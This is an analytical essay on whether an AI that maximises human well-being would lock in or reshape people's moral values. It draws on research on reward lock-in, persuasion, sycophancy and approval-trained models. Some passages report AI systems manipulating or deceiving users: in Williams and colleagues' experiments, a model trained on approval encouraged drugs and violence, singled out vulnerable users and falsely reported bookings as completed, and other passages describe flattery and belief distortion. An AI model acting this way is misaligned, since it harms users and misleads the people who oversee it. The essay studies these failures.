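In *Do conservatives really have better mental well-being than liberals?*, Schaffner, Hershewe and colleagues (2025) found that among about 60,000 American adults, the very conservative rated their own mental health 19 points higher than the very liberal did on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank to 11 points after the researchers allowed for age, religion, money and recent life events. They then asked 500 people about their "mental health" and another 500 about their "overall mood". Conservatives were almost 11 percentage points more likely than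 liberals to call their mental health excellent or very good, but the gap disappeared for mood.

Conservatives may have overstated their mental health because they attach more stigma to the term, or they may cope better in the long run without being in a better mood day to day. Either explanation leaves open whether they are happier, because Schaffner and colleagues did not ask the happiness question used in earlier surveys.

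A stronger test is to follow the same people over time. Valdes (2025) did this in *Across borders and time* with four waves of data from New Zealand. In a standard analysis, people who justified the social system more strongly later became more satisfied with their lives, and this satisfaction in turn predicted that they would place themselves higher on the social scale. The effect disappeared when Valdes used more robust methods. Perhaps people who are generally satisfied also tend to think their society is fair, in which case an AI would not make anyone happier by teaching them to accept inequality.

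## Would the same AI block moral change that people are later glad of?

People's prior judgement seems to offer some protection against an AI that would reshape them. Miriam at thirty-five would have refused her new role, and people who care about animals would refuse to stop caring. An AI's makers might therefore tell it to prevent any moral change people reject in advance. But most free people in a slaveholding society may reject abolition, and an AI with this instruction would then protect slavery.

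People can object to a coming moral change in the same way whether it is corruption or progress. A pacifist may foresee grandchildren who glorify war, and a planter may foresee grandchildren who are ashamed of his plantation. Both think their grandchildren will have gone wrong. Both may be sincere, deeply upset and right about what their grandchildren will think. If the AI knows only that they object, it cannot tell which of them to side with.

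The AI could also consider why people opposed abolition. Some planters believed that slaves were content, which the facts would have undermined. Others saw every day what slavery did to people and defended it anyway. An AI that followed informed prior judgements would therefore have discounted only some of the opposition.

### Counting the enslaved

An AI that maximises human well-being has to count the well-being of enslaved people too. It would weigh their gains from abolition against the slaveholders' anger.

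Suppose a society has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are slaves. Abolition lowers each free person's well-being by 2 units a year for ten years, through resentment and lost income, and permanently raises each freed slave's well-being by 10 units a year. The 900 free people lose 18,000 units in total and the freed slaves gain 1,000 a year, so the gains take eighteen years to equal the losses.

| What is different | How far ahead the AI looks | Total change from abolition |
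|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 years | +12,000 |
| The AI has a shorter horizon | 15 years | −3,000 |
| Only 50 of the 1,000 people are slaves | 30 years | −4,000 |
| The free never get over their loss | 30 years | −24,000 |

Counting the enslaved often changes the sum by enough to favour abolition. In the slave states of the United States in 1860, about a third of the population were slaves. With that proportion and the same invented figures, abolition would raise total well-being from the first year. The AI could also reduce the losses of people who oppose abolition. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and paid the slaves nothing. That was unjust, but it shows how an AI might buy off opposition that it would otherwise have to count as a reason for delay.

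The table also shows that the slaves' protection depends little on their rights. If there are few enough slaves, or their masters mind abolition enough, the AI leaves them enslaved. It might produce even more well-being by keeping slavery, making it milder and teaching slaves to accept it.

The reply is a weaker defence of an AI that follows prior judgement. If the AI goes by the majority, 900 free people outvote 100 slaves. If anyone may veto a moral change, one slaveholder can block abolition, and slavery continues because keeping it requires no change. Weighting each person's judgement by how much they stand to gain or lose would help the slaves, but then the AI is adding up well-being again instead of deferring to anyone.

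Enslaved people do not always reject slavery as an institution. Many freed slaves in ancient Rome went on to own slaves. An AI could have satisfied such people by freeing them one at a time, without changing anyone's view of slavery.

### Scoring the future by today's values

Carroll and colleagues give deference to prior judgement a mathematical form. Under an *initial-values objective*, the AI scores every moment by the values the person held at the start. If θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the beginning, the AI maximises the expected value of

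R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

over H steps. The real-time objective has the same terms, except that each moment's score comes from the values the person holds by then. Fixing the values at θ₀ seems to remove the temptation to make people easier to satisfy, because their later satisfaction no longer adds anything.

Scoring the AI by a person's original values does protect Bob, whom it could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Under his original values, the AI scores 100 points over ten steps for leaving him alone and −1,000 for converting him. But the scores are the same for Diana, who is too tired to exercise, so the AI never nudges her to exercise, although she would have been glad of the nudge afterwards.

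The results are worse if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. His starting values then favour more conspiracy theories, so the AI supplies them. If he happens to stop believing them and wants the AI to stop, it draws him back in, because his new opinion does not count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", a term adapted from *value lock-in*. Value lock-in means fixing one set of values so that later correction becomes unlikely, and people usually discuss it on the scale of whole societies. An AI that advised everyone for decades could do to a society what this one does to Bob.

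Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn the current preferences of a user, Charlie, and then train the chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people about their values again every year and updating the AI may not be enough, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state may ask to stay there. A slaveholding society that voted on its AI's instructions every year could renew the same ones each time, especially if the AI had discouraged abolitionists between votes.

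The AI may also have to keep people away from experiences that could change them. Suppose the *Overcooked* player who has no interest in carrying onions wanders to the far side of the kitchen and notices that she could help the team by bringing one back with almost no effort. Carrying it would make her like carrying onions and want to divide the work differently. An AI with an initial-values objective would stop her from putting the onion in the pot, even if that lowered the team's score. Hearing a preacher or visiting a slaughterhouse could change a person's values in a similar way.

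### Derek the poet

An AI that scores everything by people's starting values can still push them away from those values. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did become a poet, he would hate the life.

Under the initial-values objective, the AI makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, because it counts only the original Derek's scores and he valued a poet's life highly. Getting what he first wanted changes Derek's values. The new Derek would score each further step at −10, but the AI ignores this however long his misery lasts.

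The two objectives fail in different cases, assuming that the AI looks more than two steps ahead.

| The person at the start | What the AI does under a real-time objective | What it does under an initial-values objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Bob, who is already a conspiracy theorist | Keeps him one | Keeps him one |
| Diana, who is too tired to exercise | Nudges her, and she is glad | Leaves her on the couch |
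| Derek, who longs to be a poet | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet, and he hates it |

Something like Derek's case can happen with moral values. Suppose a young nurse cares above all about treating as many patients as possible. An AI that scored her whole career by this ideal would encourage her to take every extra shift. If the overwork made her indifferent to her patients, the AI would have corrupted her by helping her live up to her own standards.

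The young nurse surely also wants not to become indifferent, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about one's own future values. If the AI could count such preferences, it might spare her that change. But it would also count the planter's preference never to become an abolitionist. Counting these preferences therefore protects people against corruption but also strengthens lock-in.

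### Is it a harm to keep people as they are?

Blocking a welcome moral change need not make anyone unhappy. Suppose a woman would have come to care about farm animals at forty, but her AI assistant steers her away from everything that might have moved her. She doesn't miss a concern she never acquired. Changing people against their will at least provokes complaints that an AI can count, but blocking a welcome change may provoke none, because nobody becomes the person who would have been glad of it.

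Ammann argues that obstruction can still be a moral harm when it prevents *legitimate value change*, meaning change through a process that respects a person's self-determination. Her example is a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits through which they might acquire new values. Most people would call it authoritarian. On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, such a society exposes its members to arbitrary power, and on Charles Taylor's, it prevents them from determining the shape of their own lives.

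Ammann adds that people would still endorse this freedom after reflection. Kant's categorical imperative implies that anyone who wants to be free to revise her own values should want others to have that freedom. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know what position they would hold in it, and Ammann thinks they would choose to protect everyone's freedom to change. John Stuart Mill observed that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should preserve some liberty to change their minds.

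The appeal to Rawls is open to doubt. Someone who did not know her future position might worry about becoming the victim of other people's new values, and prefer a society in which tolerant values were hard to dislodge. Mill's argument is harder to answer, because it also applies to the makers of the AI. Whenever they fixed people's values, they would probably lock in some mistakes. That is a reason to leave people able to change their values, although it does not show that the next change will be an improvement.

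A desire theorist could count this freedom as part of well-being if people want it, and an objective-list theorist could put self-determination on the list. A hedonist would value it only for its effects on how people feel. So a hedonistic AI might obstruct a legitimate change and find no harm in doing so, even if Ammann is right that the obstruction was harmful.

### Value collapse

Ammann also describes how people can lose the ability to revise their values without anyone trying to stop them. She builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of *value collapse*, which goes roughly as follows.

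1. What people value affects what they notice. Someone who values curiosity is more likely to notice it in others.
2. An explicit measure narrows their attention. When a school starts to rank students by their average grades, teachers and students concentrate on what raises the average.
3. The measure leaves out some things that people care about, such as wisdom or a sense of civic duty.
4. Because people now pay less attention to these things, they are less likely to notice that the measure has left them out.
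5. The measured values come to dominate people's decisions, and the others fade.

People can seldom state exactly what they value at the first attempt, so they depend on noticing mistakes and correcting them. Ammann worries that AI weakens this process. In her example, a person screening job applications might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI that applies the firm's existing criteria more strictly would reject that candidate, and the firm might never learn what it had missed. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on what someone already values makes them less likely to discover something new to value.

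The AI in the 2012 discussion models each person's well-being very well, so it doesn't start with a crude measure and at first avoids the worst of the problem. But an accurate account of what people value today may still leave out what they have yet to learn to value, and they may trust it more than a crude one. Ammann does not claim that explicit measures always have this effect. Grades and other numbers let people compare things that would otherwise be hard to compare, and people might find other ways to keep noticing their mistakes.

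One reader of Ammann's argument rejected its starting point, arguing that nobody should want their final values to change. The reader thought people's opinions about how to organise society should change over time, but took this to show that those opinions are not final values. On this view, the opinions rest on more basic values, including values about how opinions should change, which people should identify and then keep forever.

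This view is attractive. If I care about my children for their own sake, I do not want to stop caring about them next year. The view can also allow for a good deal of moral progress. A slaveholder whose most basic aim was to treat people justly could give up slavery without giving up that aim, and an AI serving that aim would help him see his mistake.

But the reader also admitted that people are confused about their values and cannot easily tell which ones are final. To preserve a slaveholder's final values, an AI would first have to find out whether he ultimately valued justice, his family's rank or both. If it guessed wrong, it could preserve the wrong thing permanently. So even someone who thinks final values should never change has a reason not to lock them in until people know what they are.

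### A model of assistants that hold people back

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that was faithful to its picture of their values. All three work at Google DeepMind. Their model represents a person's values as a point, V, in a space with many dimensions. The assistant's picture of those values is another point, M, and the values that best fit the person's social environment are a third, E. At each step, the assistant moves its picture some way towards the person's current values:

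new M = M + λ(V − M)

where λ is the rate at which the assistant learns. The person's values change for four reasons.

| What moves the person's values | Change at each step | Default strength |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, which pulls them towards its picture | α(M − V) | α = 0.1 |
| Experience of what works in the environment | w(E − V) | w = 0.05 |
| The people they know | A pull towards those people's average | 0.05 |
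| Chance | A small random movement | 0.001 |

The environment can change slowly or suddenly. People get more utility the closer their values are to E, and Tomašev and colleagues say this utility may stand for happiness or for how well people coordinate. People rely on the assistant more when its picture agrees with their values, even if both are far from E.

A simplified case with one dimension, no friends and no randomness shows the mechanism. The assistant's influence is 0.3, the person's rate of learning from experience is 0.1, the best-fitting value is 1, and the assistant's picture of the person stays at 0. The person starts at 0 and moves to 0.1, then 0.16, then 0.196. She stops at 0.25, where the assistant pulls her back by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and experience pulls her forward by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Without the assistant, she would have continued towards 1.

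She stays at 0.25 only because the assistant never updates its estimate of her values. If it closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and her values at each step, it pulls her back less and less, and she approaches 1. But she takes about a hundred steps to get nine-tenths of the way, compared with 22 without an assistant.

If the environment keeps moving, even an assistant that learns holds people back permanently. For one person and an environment that moves steadily by v at each step, Tomašev and colleagues' equations give

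distance behind = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, with default settings and a drift of 0.002 per step, the person is 0.04 behind if the assistant has no influence, 0.08 behind if its influence is 0.1, and 0.24 behind if it is 0.5. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that the combined error of the person and the assistant always grows as this influence increases. The gap between the person and the assistant's picture is 0.02 whatever the influence, so no growing disagreement with the assistant warns her. In the model, she relies on it more than 99 per cent of the time. They call this a "trust trap".

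They also simulated 1,000 people with 60 dimensions of value. After a sudden change in the environment, people took longer to recover when their assistants had more influence. Recovery was slowest when strong influence was combined with slow learning. In a smaller experiment with an extreme change, people whose assistants had an influence of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had an influence of 0.5 stayed far from the best-fitting values and kept using their assistants.

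The delay can also spread to institutions. In one extension of the model, the environment moves partly towards what people already value, as laws might follow public opinion. If this pull is as strong as people's learning from experience, the environment moves at half its independent speed when assistants have no influence, a third when their influence is 0.1, and a seventh when it is 0.5. Cautious assistants could plausibly slow a whole society's moral change in this way without blocking any particular reform.

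The conclusion that people would be better off without the delay depends on what E represents. Tomašev and colleagues stipulate that moving towards E is good for people. They acknowledge that real environments can drift in harmful directions, such as the erosion of human rights, and that strong loyalty to people's earlier values might then protect them. In the reduced case, the person ends up at 0.25 whether 0 stands for accepting slavery and 1 for rejecting it, or 0 stands for respecting minorities and 1 for persecuting them as a new regime rewards people for doing.

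The same difficulty affects their proposed remedy, that the assistant reduce its influence and learn faster when a person falls behind. This worked in their simulations, but the assistant has to know how far the person's values are from E, so in practice someone would have to decide which new values people should catch up with.

Unlike the assistants, an AI that maximised utility in this model would have a reason to help people towards E as fast as possible. It would speed up whichever change a society was ready to reward, whether that was abolition or persecution. The assistants delay change because they keep acting on an old picture of people's values, not because they are concerned for people's well-being.

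The model also leaves out births and deaths. This is a large omission, because one of the main ways a society's morals change is that younger generations replace older ones. The model also can't be used to estimate how strongly real assistants pull people towards their past values, because its makers chose the strength of that pull themselves.

### How well do people foresee their own change?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, found evidence that people underestimate how much their values will change, so they might tell an AI to leave too little room for that change. In their study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten values, such as success, security and hedonism, were to them. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

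The researchers compared how much people of one age expected to change with how much people ten years older said they had changed, for example thirty-year-olds with forty-year-olds. The younger group consistently expected less change than the older group reported. The difference shrank with age but was still there among people over fifty.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relies on people's memories of themselves and that data on actual change would be more convincing. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case their predictions could be right.

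Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated this objection. In another study, they asked 7,130 adults about things that are easy to remember, such as their favourite type of music and the name of their best friend. People expected fewer of these to change over the next ten years than people ten years older said had changed over the last ten.

For personality, the researchers could also compare people's answers with measured change, using results from 3,808 other adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where a higher number means less change, these adults' two results scored 0.52. The score was 0.51 for people's current and remembered personalities, but 0.65 for their current and predicted personalities. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little.

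The comparison with measured change is useful but imperfect, because it involved different people and different questionnaires. People also answer inconsistently, which can look like real change when they take two tests years apart. The study didn't measure anyone's *values* twice, so the finding about values still relies on memory. The volunteers came through the website of a popular television show, and 82 per cent of those in the values study were women.

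People might also predict little change because they don't know which way they will change. To test this, the researchers asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed as a person over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. Those who predicted their future change again expected less than people ten years older reported.

If the finding holds for moral values, people may agree too readily to an AI that keeps to their present values. They would expect to want the same things in ten years, so the restriction would seem minor. Quoidbach and colleagues found a similar mistake with concerts. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. Someone who no longer likes a band can skip the concert, but she may find it much harder to get free of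 an AI that has spent ten years keeping her values the same.

### Do people see moral decline where there is none?

People may also misjudge moral change in the society around them. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert combined earlier surveys with studies of their own. They found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed this for at least 70 years. Yet people's reports of their contemporaries' morality, such as how kindly others treated them, did not get worse over time.

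Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and that bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, which would make the present look bad and the past look better than it was. In support, they found that the impression of decline weakened, disappeared or reversed when respondents judged people they knew well or times before their own birth.

If people report moral decline in every decade, whatever is happening, an AI that treats their alarm as evidence of harm cannot use their reports to tell when something is going wrong. If it took the reports at face value, it would keep trying to restore an earlier morality, and might undo changes that people would have come to value.

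This evidence could miss some moral changes, however, because people judge their contemporaries by their own standards, which may have changed along with the behaviour. If a society became crueller and came to expect less kindness, people might go on saying that others treated them well. The surveys also deal mainly with everyday decency, such as kindness and honesty. A society of polite and generous slaveholders could score well on such questions for generations, and its scores might not change when it came to see slavery as wrong.

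## What do experiments show about AI systems and people's values?

No deployed AI system maximises human well-being, so no experiment can test the whole argument about what such a system would do. The closest existing systems are chatbots trained partly on people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings are a crude measure of well-being. But researchers have tested parts of the argument by studying whether AI can change people's minds through conversation alone, whether training on approval leads to influence that people would reject, and whether people's moral judgements are stable enough for an AI to learn from.

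### Can AI change people's values by persuasion alone?

In the 2012 discussion, the critics and the participant disagreed about how far persuasion alone can change what people value.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants in total. In the first three, people rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

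| Who argued for the position | Average shift towards it, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
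| AI | About 13 points |

The AI also persuaded a larger share of the people who opposed the position at the start. Of those who talked to the AI, 48 per cent supported the position afterwards, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. So the AI can be considerably more persuasive than a very good debater, unless the 2012 ban on non-human methods also limits it to human speed, in which case it may do no better.

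Conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. These findings count against the participant's view that an argument's merits limit how far it can persuade. But the debaters had picked the ten positions because they expected to argue them well, so the experiments did not test whether an AI could persuade people to accept a position that has few good arguments for it.

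The effects of a single conversation also mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the same people again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up, so it is somewhat weaker evidence.

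The conversations also worked largely through factual claims, so they probably changed people's beliefs more than their values.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of either conversation. The AI changed how much people gave that day, but there is no sign that it made them care more about distant children.

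Some changes of belief have lasted longer. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, much as the AI does to Bob in the mathematical example. They also cite research in which AI changed people's moral stance. This comes closer to moral change if the new stance lasts.

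An AI that advised people for years could talk to each of them many times. If each conversation permanently moved someone by 1.9 points and the effects added up, weekly conversations would move her by about 49 points, half the scale, in six months. But the effects might not add up. She could tire of the argument, hear the other side from friends, or have already accepted as much as she ever would. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect to future research. Their results are strong evidence that AI can change many people's opinions by ordinary argument, but researchers measured no lasting moral change in anyone in these experiments.

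### Does training on approval reward influence that people would reject?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful answers, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Some users wanted emotional support or advice on whether to try something risky, while others asked about politics or wanted help with a booking.

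Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users approved. It also told users that their bookings had gone through when they had failed. In one version of the experiment, only 2 per cent of the users who wanted emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from clues in their messages and background, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem.

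Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but it did little good, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round. That helped in some cases, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about failed bookings to suggesting that the user might not want to travel after all.

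When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. But the training had rewarded only approval, so an AI's stated concern for well-being is poor evidence that its training rewarded well-being.

The main limit of this work is that the researchers decided when the simulated users would approve. They acknowledge that one set-up, in which users enjoyed taking a harmful risk and then rated the AI more highly, was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit misplaced approval where it exists, but not how often real people give it. They also provide little evidence about long horizons, which are important to the theoretical incentive to change people. Training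 over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the model noticeably more harmful than training over one or two.

### Flattery and moral judgement

Later research with real people suggests that misplaced approval is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when chatbots tell people they have behaved well. They first collected 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

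The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned people to an AI that endorsed their behaviour or one that did not.

On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points in the imagined quarrels and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about one and a half points in the imagined quarrels and half a point in the real ones. Yet they rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who trained an AI on these ratings would reward it for making people less willing to repair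 their relationships.

The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. This might explain part of the effect, although the researchers examined it only as an exploratory question. Leaving out the other person would also be a serious omission for an AI that maximises everyone's well-being, because that person's well-being counts too.

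Both groups talked to an AI or read its response, so we cannot tell how much the flattering AI made people more self-righteous and how much the other AI made them more self-critical. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight afterwards, before anyone had time to apologise or reconsider. And someone who decides she was right to snap at her sister has not necessarily changed her view of how people should treat their sisters. Her view might change if an AI excused her every week for years, but one conversation cannot show whether it would.

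The participants liked what the flattering AI told them, but the reported results also do not show whether they would have rejected its influence had they learned how it affected them. To find out whether people reject influence they once approved of, we need evidence about regret.

### Do approval and regret point in opposite directions?

The best evidence so far comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude. They found that potentially distorting conversations received higher ratings, and that some users regretted messages the AI had drafted. This seems to suggest that people approve now of what they will regret later, though the details are more complicated.

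The main sample of conversations came from one week in December 2025. The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude itself classified the conversations, and in a check, more than 95 per cent of its classifications were within one severity level of human judgements.

The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs about reality, made up 0.076 per cent of the December sample, or about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, users asked whether they had behaved wrongly or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave a firm verdict and sometimes told them to end the relationship, without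 asking what they valued. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or said she wished she had trusted her own instincts. When they found such signs, the ratings depended on the kind of distortion.

| What the conversation contained | Approval compared with the average rated conversation |
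|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not really her own | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Much lower |

Users who already regretted what they had done gave the AI poor ratings, so ratings do sometimes reflect regret. This result is partly due to the method, because the researchers often relied on expressions of regret to identify a distorted action or value judgement. Still, the ratings used to train an AI would provide some warning when people quickly regretted its influence.

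Users who had adopted a false belief gave no such warning. Most of them went on believing it, and some thanked the AI for opening their eyes. Their approval was high because the AI had succeeded in influencing them. The main counterargument to the 2012 participant predicts this pattern, although for morals rather than beliefs. Nobody had to design the AI to produce it.

Approval ratings may be most misleading when users' regret comes after the rating. Suppose 100 people send messages an AI wrote for them. Eighty give the AI a thumbs-up, but a month later half of those 80 wish they had written the message themselves. The developer would see 80 satisfied users, although only 40 are still satisfied. Sharma and colleagues could not measure this kind of regret because they examined each conversation separately and did not follow users over time.

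The same limit affects their evidence on values. In the December sample they found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not her own, which is the distortion closest to moral change. They could have detected such a case only if the user had realised this and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had changed gradually, and who was happy with the change, would have looked like any other satisfied user.

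Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which of several answers people would prefer, then use its predictions, rather than raw ratings, as the reward for training an AI. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 possible answers to each, and used the preference model to pick one. The answers it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked without it.

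This effect is milder than what Williams and colleagues found, which suggests that a well-designed training signal need not encourage this kind of influence as strongly as raw approval might. However, the signal tested here did not discourage it much either. The prompts were artificial and the AI that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller.

### Are people's moral judgements stable enough to guide an AI?

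An AI that tried to respect people's moral judgements, whether before or after a change, would first have to find out what they are. This is harder if people change their answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how often they do.

They asked members of the public to imagine that two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. The descriptions of the patients differed in up to eight respects:

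- how many children depended on the patient
- how many years of life the transplant would add
- how long the patient had been waiting
- how likely the patient's body was to reject the kidney
- how many hours a week the patient could work afterwards
- how much the patient used to drink
- how many violent crimes the patient had committed
- how obese the patient was

Participants made 60 such choices in each session and could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details each time so that people would not recognise the repeated choices. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. People who dropped out or failed the checks may well have been less consistent.

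On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient, and less so when the considerations were evenly balanced. Participants who weighed more considerations changed their answers more often, as did those who took longer to decide, though this link was weaker.

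Some of these reversals happened within a single session of about 22 minutes, so they are very unlikely to all be moral change. A count of reversals can't show whether someone changed their mind or just wasn't paying attention. Suppose Priya and Tom each face the same choice between patients A and B ten times.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
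| Priya | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B |
| Tom | A, A | A, B | A, A | B, A | A, A |

Tom and Priya both choose A eight times out of ten, so they get the same stability score. Tom seems to favour A and occasionally choose B by mistake. Priya may have come to think that B has the better claim, or she may just have been tired in the last session.

An AI can reduce the effect of random slips by asking more than once and taking the majority answer. If Tom favours A but gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. But the same method would hide a real change in Priya's preference, because her eight earlier answers outnumber her two later ones.

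Keswani and colleagues therefore also looked at how people seemed to reach their decisions. For each session, they fitted a simple statistical model that estimated how much weight a participant gave to each fact about the patients. They compared the models' predicted choices across sessions. The further apart two sessions were, the less the predictions matched, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

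The researchers divided participants at the midpoint on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. The 147 people who were relatively stable on both came to rely more and more on the fact they considered most important. They could have got tired and taken a shortcut, or practice could have helped them work out what they really thought. An AI should presumably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but it could not tell from the choices alone which had happened. Another 153 people were relatively unstable on both measures, and the weights they gave to different facts shifted considerably from one session to the next.

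This instability made people harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one participant's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. A language model trained on everyone's answers did worse overall, and its error rate was 5 points higher for the unstable group. Predictions for unstable people also tended to get worse over time. In three cases out of four, a network trained on one session and tested on later ones made clearly more errors as the test questions got further from the training session.

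A system that learned people's moral views once and then acted on them would therefore serve some people much worse than others, even within two weeks. Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI should follow the earlier judgement, the later one, both or neither depends on why the judgement changed. They suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That would help with someone like Priya, if she could explain what had changed her mind.

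These choices were hypothetical, the participants did not allocate kidneys professionally, and a lasting moral change may take years. But moral judgements may still be a useful signal. On the easiest choices, people gave their usual answer about 94 per cent of the time, so an AI could reasonably take notice if someone began to answer those differently.

Difficult choices leave more room for unnoticed influence. Suppose a woman chooses patient A 80 per cent of the time, and her AI assistant's advice gradually reduces this to 70 per cent. To distinguish the change from her ordinary inconsistency, she would have to face the same choice well over a hundred times before it and as often after it. If the same thing happened to thousands of people, the change would be easy to see by comparing all their answers, which the company that runs the assistant might have but the woman would not.

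## Can the objective be written so that the AI prevents only harmful change?

An AI that served people's starting values would protect Miriam's independence, but also slavery. If it instead served whatever people valued at each moment, it could help them abolish slavery, but it could also talk Miriam out of running her firm. A better objective must stop moral changes that people would be right to reject and allow those they would be right to welcome.

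We can apply the test only to cases where we already know the right answer. Most people today would say that the AI wronged Miriam and that abolition was progress. Bob and Diana are a simpler pair of cases for objectives that add up scores. The AI should not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it should nudge Diana off the couch.

Bob and Diana have identical numbers, so an objective that depends only on these numbers will treat them the same way and get one of them wrong. To get both right, it must use other information, such as how the change came about or whose values are better.

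### Choosing the values to score by

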